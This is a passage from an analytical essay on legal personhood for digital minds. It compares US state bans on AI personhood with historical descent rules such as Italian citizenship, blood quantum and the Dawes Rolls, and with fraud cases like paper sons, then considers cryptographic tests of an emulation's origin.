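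If status were worth more than 51, however, even complete replacement would leave her with less than 149, and every emulation would stop at 49%. They would all be so close to the limit that a small measurement error could cause any of them to lose her status. A vague standard would spread them out, since cautious emulations would stay well below where they expected a judge to draw the line.

Governments often avoid the gap by withdrawing a benefit gradually. If Mara lost 0.6 for each per cent beyond 50%, she would keep 40% of every further gain and have no reason to jump. That would work for a tax or a subsidy but not for personhood. France has instead used a delay since 2020, applying many duties only after a firm has stayed above the threshold for five years in a row. A similar delay would give Mara time to reverse a replacement, though an employer could also wait out the five years.

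### American laws on AI personhood

None of these examples involves a law about digital minds, but several American states now have such laws. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI legal personhood, declare that it can't be conscious, or both. The article counts four enacted bans, but there may be only three. According to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), North Dakota's legislators removed the ban from their bill and passed only a general definition of "person".

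| State | What the law or bill does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Bars granting personhood to AI | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | Defines "person", without a ban | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Bars granting or recognising personhood in AI | In force since May 2024; challenged in court |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from "person" | In force since April 2026 |
| Ohio | Bars personhood and declares AI nonsentient | Three House committee hearings in 2025; no vote recorded by July 2026 |
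| Missouri | Nearly the same as Ohio | Out of House committee by March 2026; no final passage recorded |
| Oklahoma | Declares that AI is not a person | Passed the House in 2026; stopped in the Senate |
| Wisconsin | Bars AI rights and declares AI not conscious | Not enacted |

The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill told HPPR that he may bring back some of his ideas (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that Washington and South Carolina have also had bills, with a list of excluded entities copied from Utah's law.

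Many of the early bills had little to do with AI. The sponsor of Idaho's bill warned of orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves, and also mentioned robot brothels. Perhaps for that reason, neither Idaho's law nor Utah's defines "artificial intelligence". Mara could argue that her intelligence is Ruth's and only the hardware is artificial. A hostile judge could answer that software running on a computer is artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense, or that the computer is an "inanimate object", which both states also bar from legal personhood.

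In Idaho, AI "shall not be granted personhood", so Mara could argue that she isn't asking for a grant, because she is Ruth and has been a person all along. Under the Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024), however, officials and courts may neither grant personhood nor "recognize" it, which seems to block the continuity argument too, if she counts as AI.

Utah also excludes "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being", and it defines a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens*. Taxonomic domains are the broadest groups of living things, such as bacteria, and software doesn't belong to any of them. This catch-all therefore doesn't cover Mara, and a court would have to rely on the undefined words instead.

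Mara has much less room to argue that she is a person under Tennessee law. According to FastDemocracy's summary, the law excludes "a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine" from the word "person", and Mara is a software program, whatever her lineage. An earlier draft defined a natural person as a living member of the human species, but the Senate replaced that text in April 2026, according to LegiList.

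The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* has the most detailed definition. It covers "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" that produces outputs by computational methods. This includes Mara, because emulating Ruth's mind also means simulating it. Under this bill she couldn't own the flat she inherited from Ruth. Her earnings would belong to whoever was responsible for running her, and the state would declare her nonsentient even if she was in pain. The Missouri House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 1769* uses nearly the same definition.

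Where these laws clearly apply, they exclude Mara and Ivo alike because both are software, so they are not origin rules. A legislature that wanted to favour emulations would have to write an exception for programs copied from a human brain and specify how much engineered material such a program could contain.

Some of the politics behind the laws might support an exception. Ohio's sponsor argues that only humans are made in God's image, and he told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak wouldn't make it human. On that reasoning, present abilities don't matter but human descent might. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a California Law Review article, points out that the states with laws against AI personhood have also declared embryos to be people, although embryos also lack every ability that AI systems lack. Other opponents of AI personhood would probably reject the exception.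 In a think-tank report, *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) argues that legal rights should belong primarily to "embodied human beings", and Mara has no human body.

### People with artificial brain parts

A patient with a brain implant should be safe under all these laws today. She is still a living member of *Homo sapiens*, and Utah's definition sets no minimum amount of natural brain. Under Tennessee's law, only her implant is a machine. Ohio's bill could cause smaller difficulties if the implant helped her learn or solve problems, because the device might then count as an AI system. The bill assigns assets "associated with" an AI system to the person responsible for developing or operating it, so a company that ran the implant remotely might try to claim an invention the patient made with the implant's help. A court would probably resist the claim, but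 the bill has no provision for artificial parts of people.

Someone whose exocortex gradually took over from her brain would be a harder case. While her body lived, she would have a strong claim to be human under Utah's definition, even with very little biological brain left. But most American states treat a person as dead once the whole brain has permanently stopped working. If her biological brain failed and the artificial one carried on, officials would have to decide whether the artificial part counted as her brain. If it didn't, she could be legally dead while still able to talk. The statutes on AI don't specify when she would have become a machine.

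### Laws without an expiry date

For now, supporters of the American laws give up very little by backing them. AI systems had no legal personhood to lose, and the main effect, according to AI Frontiers, is to stop judges from recognising it case by case. In Kaplow's terms, legislators have replaced a possible standard with a rule before any hard case has arisen. The 14-day limit was similarly largely untested before 2016.

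The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings cases on behalf of animals, sued over Utah's law in January 2025. The group argues that legislators took over a decision that Utah's constitution leaves to the courts (Davis, *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*). The state asked the court to dismiss the case that March, and the case was still pending in June 2026. If the group wins, judges could again develop their own standard, although they might still refuse to recognise Mara.

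The laws also set no date for review. The Regulatory Review's article suggests a ten-year expiry, or a mandatory review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science of AI minds had changed materially. A finding about designed minds might not resolve any questions about emulations, so a legislature could also require a review when the first human emulation works. It would then have to reconsider its definitions while there were only a few emulations, and before any had modified their minds to fall on a particular side of the legal line.

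## How descent-based status rules have dealt with mixed ancestry

No state has yet had to classify an emulation, but many have classified people of mixed descent, and their rules are the closest historical evidence of how an origin rule might work. The comparison is seriously limited, because a person's ancestry never changes, while Mara loses an original module every month. A great-grandparent's nationality also reveals almost nothing about how someone thinks, whereas a new module could considerably change how Mara thinks. Many descent rules were tools of oppression, and some lasted for decades because the people they harmed couldn't vote, so a rule's survival doesn't show that it was fair or even useful.

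According to an article in The Conversation, the facts of someone's birth are usually beyond dispute, but governments can change their legal consequences.

### Italy's 60 million descendants

Under Italy's civil code of 1865, fathers passed citizenship to their children with no limit on generations. According to Italy's constitutional court (*Sentenza n. 63*, 2026), only about 2% of the population could vote at the time, so the rule had little effect on who held power. A 1912 law let children born in countries that made them citizens at birth, such as the United States, keep their Italian citizenship too unless they renounced it.

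More than 16 million Italians emigrated between 1876 and 1925. Later court rulings let women pass on citizenship as well as men. By 2025 the government estimated the number of people of Italian descent at over 60 million, about as many as live in Italy. Most had never asked for recognition, but someone in Brazil with one Italian among their 64 ancestors six generations back could apply at any time and gain the same citizenship as a person born in Rome.

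In March 2025 the government restricted this by decree. Someone born abroad who has another nationality now counts as never having been Italian, unless one of these conditions applies:

- The person had applied for recognition, or had received an appointment to do so, by the end of 27 March 2025.
- A parent or grandparent has only Italian citizenship, or had only that at death.
- A parent lived in Italy for at least two years in a row, after becoming Italian and before the child's birth.

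The second condition treats mixture unusually, because it excludes an ancestor who held another citizenship alongside Italian citizenship. A grandmother who took American citizenship and kept her Italian citizenship doesn't count, even if she spent most of her life in Naples.

Eight Venezuelans descended from a man born in Turin in 1837 challenged the decree. A court had recognised some of his other descendants as Italian in 2023, but these eight filed their claim on 28 March 2025, one day late. In April 2026 the Corte costituzionale ruled against them. It reasoned that a democratic people is a community with real ties, whose members live with the decisions they vote for, and that voters with no connection to Italy could decide an election without bearing its consequences.

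The judges also held that the decree took nothing away, because nobody had officially confirmed that the people it affected were citizens. They accepted its retroactive effect because a limit only on future births would have left the existing 60 million almost untouched. The article *Cittadinanza iure sanguinis e diritto dell’Unione* criticises the ruling, partly because the decree provides no individual review or real transition period. That complaint seems fair, since the Venezuelans had no duty to apply earlier and Italian courts had long treated people like them as citizens from birth.

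The dispute continues. In July 2026 the same court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether European law permits the decree, and repeated its own view that it does, according to the Corte costituzionale's *Rinvio pregiudiziale interpretativo alla Corte di giustizia* (2026). Days later, another top Italian court ruled that children born with two citizenships had not lost the Italian one when a parent naturalised abroad, as ABC News' *Italy’s highest court strengthens citizenship claims by descendants of Italian emigrants* (2026) reports. The ruling restores many family lines of citizenship that officials had treated as broken, but it doesn't remove the new limits.

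Mara could be in the Venezuelans' position if she had never asked anyone to recognise her. A legislature could declare that unregistered emulations had never been persons, and its lawyers could argue that this revoked nothing. She would be safer if she registered early, despite the risks of being on a government list.

### Canada's test of connection

From 2009, Canada had a fixed limit on citizenship by descent, under which Canadians born abroad generally couldn't pass citizenship to children also born abroad. Seven families challenged the limit, and in December 2023 an Ontario judge found it unconstitutional. In her view, it gave Canadians born abroad a "lesser class of citizenship" because, unlike Canadian-born parents, they couldn't pass their citizenship on to children born abroad (CIC News, *Ontario Superior Court rules against second-generation citizenship cut-off in Canada*, 2023).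 The government didn't appeal.

Its replacement came into force on 15 December 2025. According to IRCC's *Bill C-3* (2025), a summary by Canada's immigration department, a parent born abroad can now pass on citizenship to a child born abroad if the parent has spent at least 1,095 days in Canada. The days needn't be consecutive. The Government of Canada's *CIMM* (2025), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, explains that people maintain their connection to the country in different ways.

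Unlike Italy, Canada applied its connection test only to later births and gave citizenship automatically to people already born in the second generation or beyond. The government reasoned that a retroactive test would penalise families who couldn't have known about it in time. This choice was also much more manageable for Canada because its officials expected tens of thousands of new citizens, not tens of millions.

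But the test doesn't cover the people who worry its critics most. Fen Hampson, a professor of international affairs in Ottawa, told Fortune (2026) that Canadians dislike seeing passports go to people with "very thin ties" who have never been to the country. Many of the new citizens could fit that description, because they were born before the law changed and their parents didn't have to prove they had spent time in Canada.

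Even these automatic citizens must prove every parent–child link back to a Canadian ancestor, and information from a genealogy website alone isn't enough. The new law's terms were fairly clear, and officials approved 4,075 applications under it by the end of March 2026. By June they had paused new assessments to review some of those approvals, and IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, states that the people affected couldn't use their Canadian passports in the meantime. CIC News (2026) reports that 100 certificates are under suspicion and describes the problem as one of documents, not eligibility.

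The Canadian test still has a strict cutoff, since 1,094 days are too few. But parents can plan for it, and time in a country is obviously relevant to whether someone belongs there. A similar test for digital minds would again have to specify whether days are measured by the calendar or by the mind's own experience, since a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 1,095 days in about 26 hours. The test would also weaken the origin rule. If connection to human society is what matters, Ivo could have it after 83 years of working among people, while an emulation that had spent those years in storage might not.

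### Blood quantum

Many Native American tribes require members to have a minimum fraction of ancestry from the tribe, called *blood quantum*. A child's fraction is the average of the parents' fractions:

q(child) = (q(mother) + q(father)) / 2

If a woman with a fraction of 1 has a child with an outsider, the child's fraction is 1/2. If each later generation also has children with outsiders, the grandchild has 1/4 and the great-grandchild 1/8. Under a common minimum of one-quarter, the grandchild can join but the great-grandchild can't. Two parents with 1/4 each have children with 1/4, so a family can stay in the tribe indefinitely if its members choose partners with enough tribal ancestry.

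American officials did much to spread these rules. One definition of "Indian" in the Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 required at least one-half Indian ancestry, and many tribes later wrote minimum fractions into their constitutions. The Minnesota Chippewa Tribe tried for years to admit descendants without a minimum, but the Interior Department refused to approve this, and in 1961 the tribe settled on one-quarter. A higher minimum reduced the number of people to whom the federal government had obligations. Tribes that keep a minimum today often have different reasons, such as protecting land, payments and political control from people with remote connections to the tribe.

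Minimum-ancestry rules tend to shrink a tribe's membership over time. A projection for the Minnesota Chippewa Tribe had membership falling from roughly 41,000 in 2013 to about 9,000 by the end of the century if the tribe kept its one-quarter ancestry requirement. Membership would fall even without expulsions, because older members would die and too few of their grandchildren would qualify. In a 2022 advisory vote, most participants wanted to drop the requirement.

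Blood quantum can exclude even someone whose ancestors were all Native. A woman whose four grandparents came from four different tribes has 1/4 from each. If she has a child with a man from a fifth tribe, the child has 1/8 from each of her four, and under a one-quarter rule could qualify only through the father's tribe. A law that required a quarter of a mind to come from one particular person would likewise exclude Emma, who was averaged from thousands of brain scans.

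The fractions are only as accurate as the records behind them. Tribes usually calculate them from a base roll, an old list of members with a fraction beside each name, and the clerks who compiled these lists sometimes guessed. In 2019 the council of the Red Lake Nation, in Minnesota, decided to treat everyone on its 1958 base roll as having full Red Lake ancestry. This change to the records alone immediately raised many descendants' fractions.

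A government could do this for emulations too. If it chose a saved copy of Mara from month 400 as her new baseline, all 1,000 of her modules at that date would count as original. She could then have another 500 modules replaced without crossing a limit of one-half.

### Descent from a name on a list

The Cherokee Nation, based in Oklahoma, requires no minimum fraction of Cherokee ancestry for citizenship. Its citizens are people who can trace their descent to someone on the Dawes Rolls, which a federal commission compiled around 1900 so that the government could break up tribal land into private plots. Descendants qualify however many generations have passed. Bill John Baker, the Nation's elected leader from 2011 to 2019, was 1/32 Cherokee. The Nation now has more than 450,000 citizens.

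But the list preserved the prejudices of the people who wrote it. Some Cherokees had enslaved Black people. An 1866 treaty with the United States gave the formerly enslaved people, known as Freedmen, and their descendants the rights of native Cherokees. The commission put Freedmen on a separate roll and recorded no Cherokee fraction for them, even when they had Cherokee ancestors. In 2007 Cherokee voters limited citizenship to descendants of people on the "by blood" rolls, which took citizenship away from about 2,800 descendants of Freedmen. A federal court held in 2017 that the treaty protected their rights, and in 2021 the Cherokee Nation's Supreme Court struck the words "by blood" from the Nation's constitution.

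The Muscogee (Creek) Nation had a similar treaty, and its 1979 constitution had a similar "by blood" limit. Rhonda Grayson and Jeffrey Kennedy, who descend from people on the Creek Freedmen roll, applied unsuccessfully for citizenship. In July 2025 the Nation's Supreme Court ruled for them, holding that the limit violated the 1866 treaty.

The Freedmen cases matter to Ivo because the claims were based on a promise to people who had long lived in the Cherokee and Creek nations, and to their descendants, whether or not they had Cherokee or Creek ancestors. A law or treaty that named designed minds could give them standing in the same way, whatever they were made of. The comparison shouldn't go further, because the Freedmen were human beings whose ability to suffer was never in real doubt, while Ivo's might be.

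Officials keeping a roll of emulations would also have to decide what counts as descent. A full copy of Mara surely descends from her. If one copied module were enough, Ivo would qualify in month 1, and so would every product that included one of her modules. If officials required a complete copy, Ivo would have to argue about whether he qualified in month 1,000.

### The right to define members

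The best-known American case on whether a community should be free to choose among these rules is *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1978. Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a tribe in New Mexico, and had married a Navajo man. A 1939 tribal ordinance gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders, but not to the children of women who did. Martinez's children had grown up in the Pueblo, but they couldn't vote there or inherit her home. If their father had been the Santa Clara parent instead, they would have been full members with the same mixture of ancestry.

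Martinez argued that this violated a federal law guaranteeing equal protection within tribes. The Supreme Court held that she couldn't bring her claim in federal court, because the law allowed only people in detention to sue there. It therefore didn't rule on whether the ordinance was fair. It reasoned that the power to define membership is central to a tribe's existence as an independent political community, and that federal judges who decided such questions could do a lot of damage to a culture they didn't know well.

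There is a good case for self-definition. A community that can't decide who belongs to it may not last long, and American governments had spent more than a century trying to dissolve tribes. The equality objection is also strong. Martinez's children lost rights in the only community they had ever lived in because the parent who belonged to it was their mother rather than their father. Self-definition at least left the Pueblo able to correct this, and in 2012 its members voted to change the rule.

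Emulations could use the argument to justify running their own clubs, churches or perhaps towns, but it gives much less support to an origin rule for personhood. Martinez's children were still American citizens, and anyone who killed them could be prosecuted, whereas an origin rule could leave Ivo with no legal protection anywhere. The Pueblo was also deciding its own membership, while the legislature that ranked emulations above designed minds would probably consist of biological humans. Finally, tribal autonomy is older than the United States, and emulations would at first have no comparable history.

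### Any trace at all

Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924 had the strictest rule. It counted people as white only if they had no trace of non-white ancestry, and it banned marriage between white people and everyone else. White supremacists who feared racial mixing had campaigned for it. For most of the nineteenth century, Virginia had allowed a person with less than one-quarter African ancestry to count as white, and a 1910 law lowered the limit to less than one-sixteenth.

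The 1924 Act made one exception, for people with no more than one-sixteenth Native American ancestry and no other non-white ancestry, who still counted as white. Some of Virginia's leading families proudly claimed descent from Pocahontas, a Powhatan woman who married an English colonist in 1614, and legislators didn't want to reclassify them. Her son was one-half Native American, her granddaughter one-quarter and her great-grandson one-eighth, so her great-great-grandchildren, at one-sixteenth, were the first of her descendants who would have counted as white under the Act.

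Nobody could apply a "no trace" rule accurately. Proving purity would mean accounting for all 1,024 places in a family tree ten generations back. Officials relied on reputation, appearance and old records. Walter Plecker, the state registrar, insisted that nearly all Virginians who called themselves Indians had African ancestry. He altered birth records and sent local officials lists of surnames to watch for. The US Supreme Court struck down the marriage ban in 1967, in *Loving v. Virginia*, as a measure designed to maintain white supremacy. Even after that, the damaged records made it hard for several Virginia tribes to document their history well enough for federal recognition, and in 2018 Congress recognised six of them by statute.

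An equivalent rule for emulations would remove Mara's status after one replacement. A Pocahontas exception of one-sixteenth would let her replace 62 modules, so she would lose her status in month 63. Legislators would probably write such an exception to cover changes already common among wealthy or well-connected emulations. They might exempt a popular memory module but not a cheaper one that poor emulations used at work.

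### Applying the designs to digital minds

Suppose a complete copy of Mara from month 0 merges with a designed mind to form a new mind called Tove, with half of Tove's modules coming from each. The four designs, counting Canada's test as a variation on the first, would treat the three minds very differently.

| Rule | Mara | Ivo | Tove |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generation from a human being | Keeps status | Never gains it | Excluded as a later generation |
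| Later generations too, if the parent has three years' residence | Keeps status | Qualifies only if he counts as the child of a resident emulation | Qualifies if her emulated parent was resident |
| At least one-quarter human-derived | Loses status in month 751 | Gains it in month 250 | Qualifies |
| Descent from a listed emulation | Keeps status | Qualifies from month 1 if one module is enough | Qualifies |
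| No trace of engineering | Loses status in month 1 | Never gains it | Excluded |

The lesson about repeated mixing applies well to merged minds. If Tove merged equally with another designed mind, the result would be one-quarter human-derived, and one more such merger would bring it down to one-eighth. Human families take three generations to get from full ancestry to one-eighth, but software might do it in an afternoon. A fraction rule could therefore shrink the protected group much faster than it has shrunk any tribe. Under a rule with no minimum fraction, the group could instead grow quickly, since each merger could make a designed mind a relative of somebody's emulation. Italy let that kind of growth continue for 160 years before restricting it, but a country with emulations might have only a few weeks to act.

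The history of racial classification carries over less directly. Virginia's rule was unjust partly because the racial categories had no bearing on anyone's moral worth. A designed mind might lack consciousness, so the comparison doesn't prove that emulated and designed minds are equal. It still gives a reason to test for consciousness instead of assuming its presence or absence from descent, and to keep that judgment away from officials who, like Plecker, have already decided the answer.

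The usual complaint that people can't choose their ancestors applies fully to Ivo, who had no say in how his makers built him. It applies only partly to Mara, who didn't choose to be an emulation but did choose at least some of her replacement modules. A man who is one-eighth Chippewa can't become one-quarter Chippewa unless someone changes the records, but if Mara had kept her old modules in storage, she could reinstall 250 of them the night before an inspection and remove them the next day.

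## False claims of protected descent

If Mara reinstalled 250 old modules the night before an inspection, her claim would at least be true during the inspection. Forging her records might be easier. People have often lied about their ancestry to gain a legal status, and some of these cases give an idea of how many people lied, how officials caught them, and how the checks affected people who told the truth.

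### Paper sons

From 1882 to 1943, the United States barred most Chinese immigrants because of their race. The exceptions included merchants, teachers and their close relatives. In 1898 the Supreme Court confirmed that people born in the country to Chinese parents were citizens, so these citizens' children could enter too. In 1906 an earthquake and fire destroyed San Francisco's birth records. A Chinese man could then claim he was born in the city, and officials had no record to check.

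A man with citizenship papers could visit China, return and report the birth of a son who didn't exist. He could then sell that son's place to a stranger, who became known as a "paper son". In 1935 a wealthy restaurant owner in Kansas paid a poorer cousin $1,200 so that the owner's first son could enter the United States as the cousin's second son.

Inspectors had few documents, so they questioned applicants and their supposed relatives in detail and looked for discrepancies. Applicants memorised the answers from "coaching books", which they threw overboard before they landed, according to Prologue Magazine's *A Chinese Exclusion Act Coaching Book* (2008). The questioning usually took two or three days. FoundSF's *Beating the INS* reports that some people waited at Angel Island, the immigration station in San Francisco Bay, for up to two years for a final decision. Real sons studied for the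 interviews too, because they could look like liars if they forgot a detail.

Others paid officials to tamper with the records. Lai writes in *Island of Immortals* that prosecutors broke up a ring at the station in 1917 that had been stealing and manipulating Chinese immigrants' files. They indicted 18 people, eight of them from the Immigration Service, and courts convicted seven. According to an article hosted by Seton Hall University, each entry cost $1,400, and some officials made as much as $100,000 a year.

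Estimates of how many people falsely claimed descent vary widely. Officials recorded more than 300,000 Chinese arrivals during the exclusion era, and the most conservative estimates are that at least a quarter were unauthorised, though not all of those involved false descent. In the Los Angeles Times' *A Chinese American immigration secret emerges from the dark days of discrimination*, the historian Judy Yung, whose father was a paper son, said that 80% to 90% of the 175,000 people who came between 1910 and 1940 were paper sons, which would be at least 140,000 people. Nobody can determine the number from the files, because many paper sons held genuine citizenship papers that officials had issued based on a false statement.

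The government later invited people to confess in return for a chance at legal status. Between 1957 and 1965, 11,336 people did so, and they implicated another 19,124. Laura Lai lost her citizenship for ten years after an officer tricked her father's paper brother into talking. The officer had told him that his brothers had already confessed. Many others kept quiet, partly to protect their families. They also faced a fairly low risk of deportation, since the United States formally deported about 257 Chinese people a year between 1921 and 1964.

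### DNA tests on refugee families

In February 2008 American officials began DNA tests in Nairobi on applicants to a family reunification programme for refugees. Most applicants were Somali or Ethiopian, and many refugees had no birth certificates. Officials had heard that brokers were selling places to strangers and coaching them for interviews. The officials asked for samples without warning and compared family members on the same application with each other, but generally not with the relative in the United States.

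*For Some Refugees, Safe Haven Now Depends on a DNA Test* (Worth, 2015) reports results for the first 476 applicants in a State Department DNA-testing pilot. Only 16% were genetically related to everyone they had claimed, 39% had at least one claimed relative who didn't match, and 45% refused the test or didn't turn up. The department extended the pilot to six more African countries and about 3,000 people, and could confirm every claimed biological relationship in fewer than 20% of families.

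Journalists widely reported this as a fraud rate of over 80%, but the sociologist Jill Esbenshade disputed that interpretation in *An Assessment of DNA Testing for African Refugees* (2010). She wrote that refusals and missed appointments made up the "great majority" of failures in the larger sample, and that the government wouldn't release the detailed figures. A single mismatch or absence also counted against the whole family.

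Even among the Nairobi applicants who took the test, about 71% had at least one mismatch. But that figure overstates the share of false relationships. If a family claims five relationships and each has an independent 78% chance of being biologically true, the family has only a 29% chance of passing, the same as the rate among those applicants.

Many of the mismatches may have arisen without brokers. Relatives and neighbours often take in children whose parents have died in a war, usually without formal adoption. In some of the applicants' cultures, a word for "child" also covers nieces and nephews. Tests can expose a rape or an affair that a mother has never told her husband about. Some parents understood the official definition of a child but lied because they feared that telling the truth would mean leaving behind a child they had raised.

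When the programme reopened in 2012, after more than four years, parents had to provide a DNA match or official adoption papers for each child. Muna Guled, a Somali refugee in Ohio, had unofficially adopted her niece Roda after the girl's father died and her mother went missing. Worth reported in 2015 that Guled's two biological children had passed the test, but that 17-year-old Roda would probably have to stay in Ethiopia.

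Later tests at the American border found fewer mismatches. Defense Daily reports that immigration officers ran 3,516 rapid tests between June 2019 and September 2021, and 300, or just under 9%, came back negative. However, ELSIhub cites government figures showing that 432 of 1,747 families were deemed fraudulent in about five months of 2019. That is more than all the negative tests in the longer period, so the two sources can't be counting the same thing. The results also depend on whom officers test. In a three-day trial in May 2019, described by PolitiFact, officers tested 84 families that already looked suspicious and flagged 16. None of these figures measures how often families in general lie. The government is expanding the tests anyway, under a $10.1 million contract reported in 星島日報's *ICE擴大快速DNA檢測 驗證移民親屬關係* (2026).

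British families have a related problem. Electronic Immigration Network's *King's College London report highlights confusion over DNA evidence* describes research which found that decision-makers may hold an inconclusive DNA result against a family, although it only means the test gave no clear answer. Cheap tests designed for parents and children often give inconclusive results for other relatives, so an aunt who can't afford a better test may look less honest than one who can.

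### Indigenous identity in Canada

Canadian universities, by contrast, hardly checked at all. The University of Saskatchewan put Professor Carrie Bourassa on leave after people questioned her claim to Indigenous ancestry, and hired the Métis lawyer Jean Teillet to investigate. Bourassa resigned before the investigation was finished, so *Indigenous Identity Fraud* (Teillet, 2022) examined the wider problem instead. Teillet told CTV News that universities took applicants at their word and that "no one asked any questions at all" (*How does Indigenous identity fraud happen?*).

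Analyst News' *The Pretendians exploiting Indigenous communities through identity fraud* reports one woman's estimate that the number of people falsely passing as Indigenous in Canada is probably in the tens of thousands. The estimate can only be rough, because a university that never asks for evidence has no record of who couldn't have provided it. Global News reports that at the University of Saskatchewan, Indigenous communities now decide what evidence people need when a post or scholarship depends on being Indigenous.

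But community control doesn't guarantee that claims are checked well. APTN News' *Iqaluit family pleased with 3-year sentence for Karima Manji* reports that Manji, a Toronto woman, enrolled her twin daughters as Inuit with an Inuit organisation by filling out two forms. The daughters then received $158,254.05 in education grants reserved for Inuit students, according to Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Manji Sentenced for Defrauding Inuit Organizations* (2024). Manji had repaid all but $28,000 by her sentencing, and the judge ordered her to repay the rest.

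The judge also sentenced Manji to three years in prison, longer than the prosecution had asked for. If repayment had been the only penalty, she would have risked almost nothing by committing the fraud, because she would have had to return the money only if she was caught. According to Sarkisian's *Karima Manji gets 3 years in prison in Inuit identity fraud case*, the judge reasoned that fraudsters pay attention to each other's sentences.

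### When a false claim would pay

We know about these cases only because someone was caught or confessed, so they can't prove that more valuable statuses attract more fraud. They probably do, though, and legal personhood would be worth more to a designed mind than a scholarship is to a student. Digital records are also easy to alter. As at Angel Island, a false claimant might not even need to forge anything, because a technician at a scanning company could sell a genuine certificate for a mind that never came from a scan.

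Let V be the value of the status, p the chance that a false claim succeeds, C the cost of the forgery and F the penalty for getting caught. If every failed claim leads to the penalty, lying pays when:

pV > C + (1 − p)F

Suppose Ivo hasn't installed any of Mara's modules but claims to be an emulation. The status would be worth $30,000 a year to him for ten years, or $300,000 in total. The forgery costs $40,000, and the penalty if he is caught is $100,000. With a 40% chance of success, his expected gain is $120,000 and his expected cost is $100,000, so he would profit from lying. With a 30% chance, his expected gain falls to $90,000 and his expected cost rises to $110,000, so he would lose money.

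The result changes a lot if he has nothing to lose or if he can share the forged history with copies of himself.

| Ivo's situation | Forgery cost per mind | Penalty | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies alone | $40,000 | $100,000 | 35% |
| Lies alone, can't pay a fine | $40,000 | $0 | 13% |
| Shares the forgery among 1,000 copies | $40 | $100,000 | 25% |
| Shares it, and none can pay | $40 | $0 | 0.013% |

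The second row may be the most realistic for a single mind. A designed mind without legal standing owns nothing, so a court can't fine it. The state could threaten to delete it instead, but that would be monstrous if the mind turned out to be conscious, and would be a weak deterrent if its owner was about to delete it anyway. The table leaves out the risk that discovering one shared forgery could expose all 1,000 copies, much as one confession could expose a whole paper family.

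Stricter checks would make false claims less likely to succeed, but would also exclude some genuine emulations. Suppose 1,000 minds apply, 900 of them genuine, and the examiners reject 90% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. They would turn away 90 impostors and 90 genuine emulations. The emulations they rejected would mostly be those with missing or damaged records, perhaps because the company that scanned them had gone bankrupt.

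### Lies told by owners

An owner might also lie about a designed mind's descent. A company could want its minds to vote for the laws it prefers, or to take on debts that the company would otherwise have to pay. A kinder owner might believe that a mind deserved rights and see no other way to get them. In either case, the mind might not know about the lie. If the owner had trained it on someone's diaries and told it that it was that person, the mind could make the false claim and still pass a lie detector. Punishing the mind would then do little to deter the owner.

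Owners could have an even stronger reason to lie in the other direction, by denying that a mind is an emulation. Suppose a company has Ruth's scan and starts a second emulation from it. If it admits this, the emulation is a legal person and the company must pay her. If it deletes the scan records, removes her memories of Ruth's name and family, and sells her as a designed assistant, it can treat her as property. It could also train her to believe that engineers built her.

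People in power have hidden descent before, as Plecker and the compilers of the Dawes Rolls did. Employers have also profited from controlling people's papers. One Chinese immigrant remembered a California rancher in the 1920s who held the papers of unauthorised workers so that they would work for him. The owner of an emulation would have more control than any of them, because he could edit her memory as well as her file.

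The same formula applies to him, with p as the chance that nobody finds out. Suppose owning the emulation instead of employing her is worth $300,000 over ten years, hiding her origin costs $10,000, and the fine is $100,000. If he has a 90% chance of going undetected, he expects to gain $270,000 at a cost of $20,000. The fine would have to exceed $2.6 million to deter him. If the chance of getting caught rose from 10% to 50%, a fine just over $280,000 would be enough.

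The gain would be smaller if wages barely covered the cost of computing, as Hanson expects. While wages are higher, a company could run thousands of hidden copies and save money on each one. But whatever the wage, an owner can also copy, edit and delete the emulation without asking her.

A hidden emulation is also less likely to be noticed than a false claimant. Ivo has to apply for his status, which gives officials a chance to examine him, whereas the hidden emulation may not know that she can apply. A government that counted only false applications could conclude that its main problem was designed minds pretending to be human, even if far more emulations were working as somebody's property. A rule based on present features wouldn't solve this, because owners would still gain by suppressing or concealing whichever features the law protected.

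The law could let anyone bring a case on a mind's behalf and pay rewards to employees who report hidden scans. It could also offer an amnesty to owners who come forward, preferably without making them incriminate everyone they traded with, since fear of incriminating others kept many paper sons silent. Inspectors could check a random sample of minds sold as designed, but they would need a test that still works after the owner has edited both the mind and its records.

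## Technical tests of where a digital mind came from

An owner who edits a mind and its records may still leave some evidence of its origin. Inspectors could examine records made when the mind was created, its internal structure and its behaviour. Nobody can test these methods on a human emulation yet, so the closest experiments are on language models, whose developers often suspect rivals of copying them.

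A language model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. They normally start at random values. Someone with a finished model can train it further (*fine-tuning*) or combine its weights with those of another model (*merging*). They can also train a separate model on its outputs (*distillation*). Building an imitation of a person from her diaries is roughly the same process as distillation.

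### Records made at creation

Suppose the company that scans Ruth's brain computes a *hash* of the scan file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. The company signs the hash with a secret digital key and lodges it with a public registry. Years later, anyone with the file can recompute the hash and confirm that the file is the one the company signed. Mara could add a signed entry for each replacement. If every entry included the hash of the one before, removing an entry from the middle would leave the next one with a hash that didn't match.

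The signature proves that someone used the company's key, but a dishonest technician could use that key to sign a designed mind. Secure hardware would make this harder. A sealed chip inside the microscope could sign each image as the camera took it, and a similar chip in a computer could report which program the computer had loaded. A forger would then have to break into a chip or put somebody else's brain under the microscope.

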